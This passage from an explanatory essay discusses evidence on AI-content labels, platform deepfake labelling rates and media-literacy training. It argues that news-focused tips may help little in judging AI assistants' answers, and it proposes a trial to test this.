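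When only some items carry a warning, people also find the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive subjects such as elections and health. When the researchers uploaded AI content that carried standard marks of its origin, the platforms labelled 61% of it. Viewers who have learned to look for labels may therefore trust unlabelled deepfakes more than before.

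### Training people to judge for themselves

Media-literacy training doesn't depend on a platform's cooperation, but most of the strong evidence on it concerns news. Guess and colleagues (2020) found that brief tips on spotting false stories helped Americans and educated Indians tell false headlines from mainstream ones, but had no clear effect in a rural Indian sample. In experiments in the US, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that media-literacy tips and similar measures also made people more sceptical of true information. Labels and general warnings about AI have the same side effect.

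The news tips may also work poorly for assistants' answers. They teach readers to notice an unfamiliar website or a sensational headline, while an assistant presents good and bad answers in the same calm prose. Ben would need to learn which kinds of questions assistants often get wrong and how to find a source that doesn't depend on the assistant. A useful trial would teach people this, then give them a mix of right and wrong answers a month later and count how many of each they accepted.
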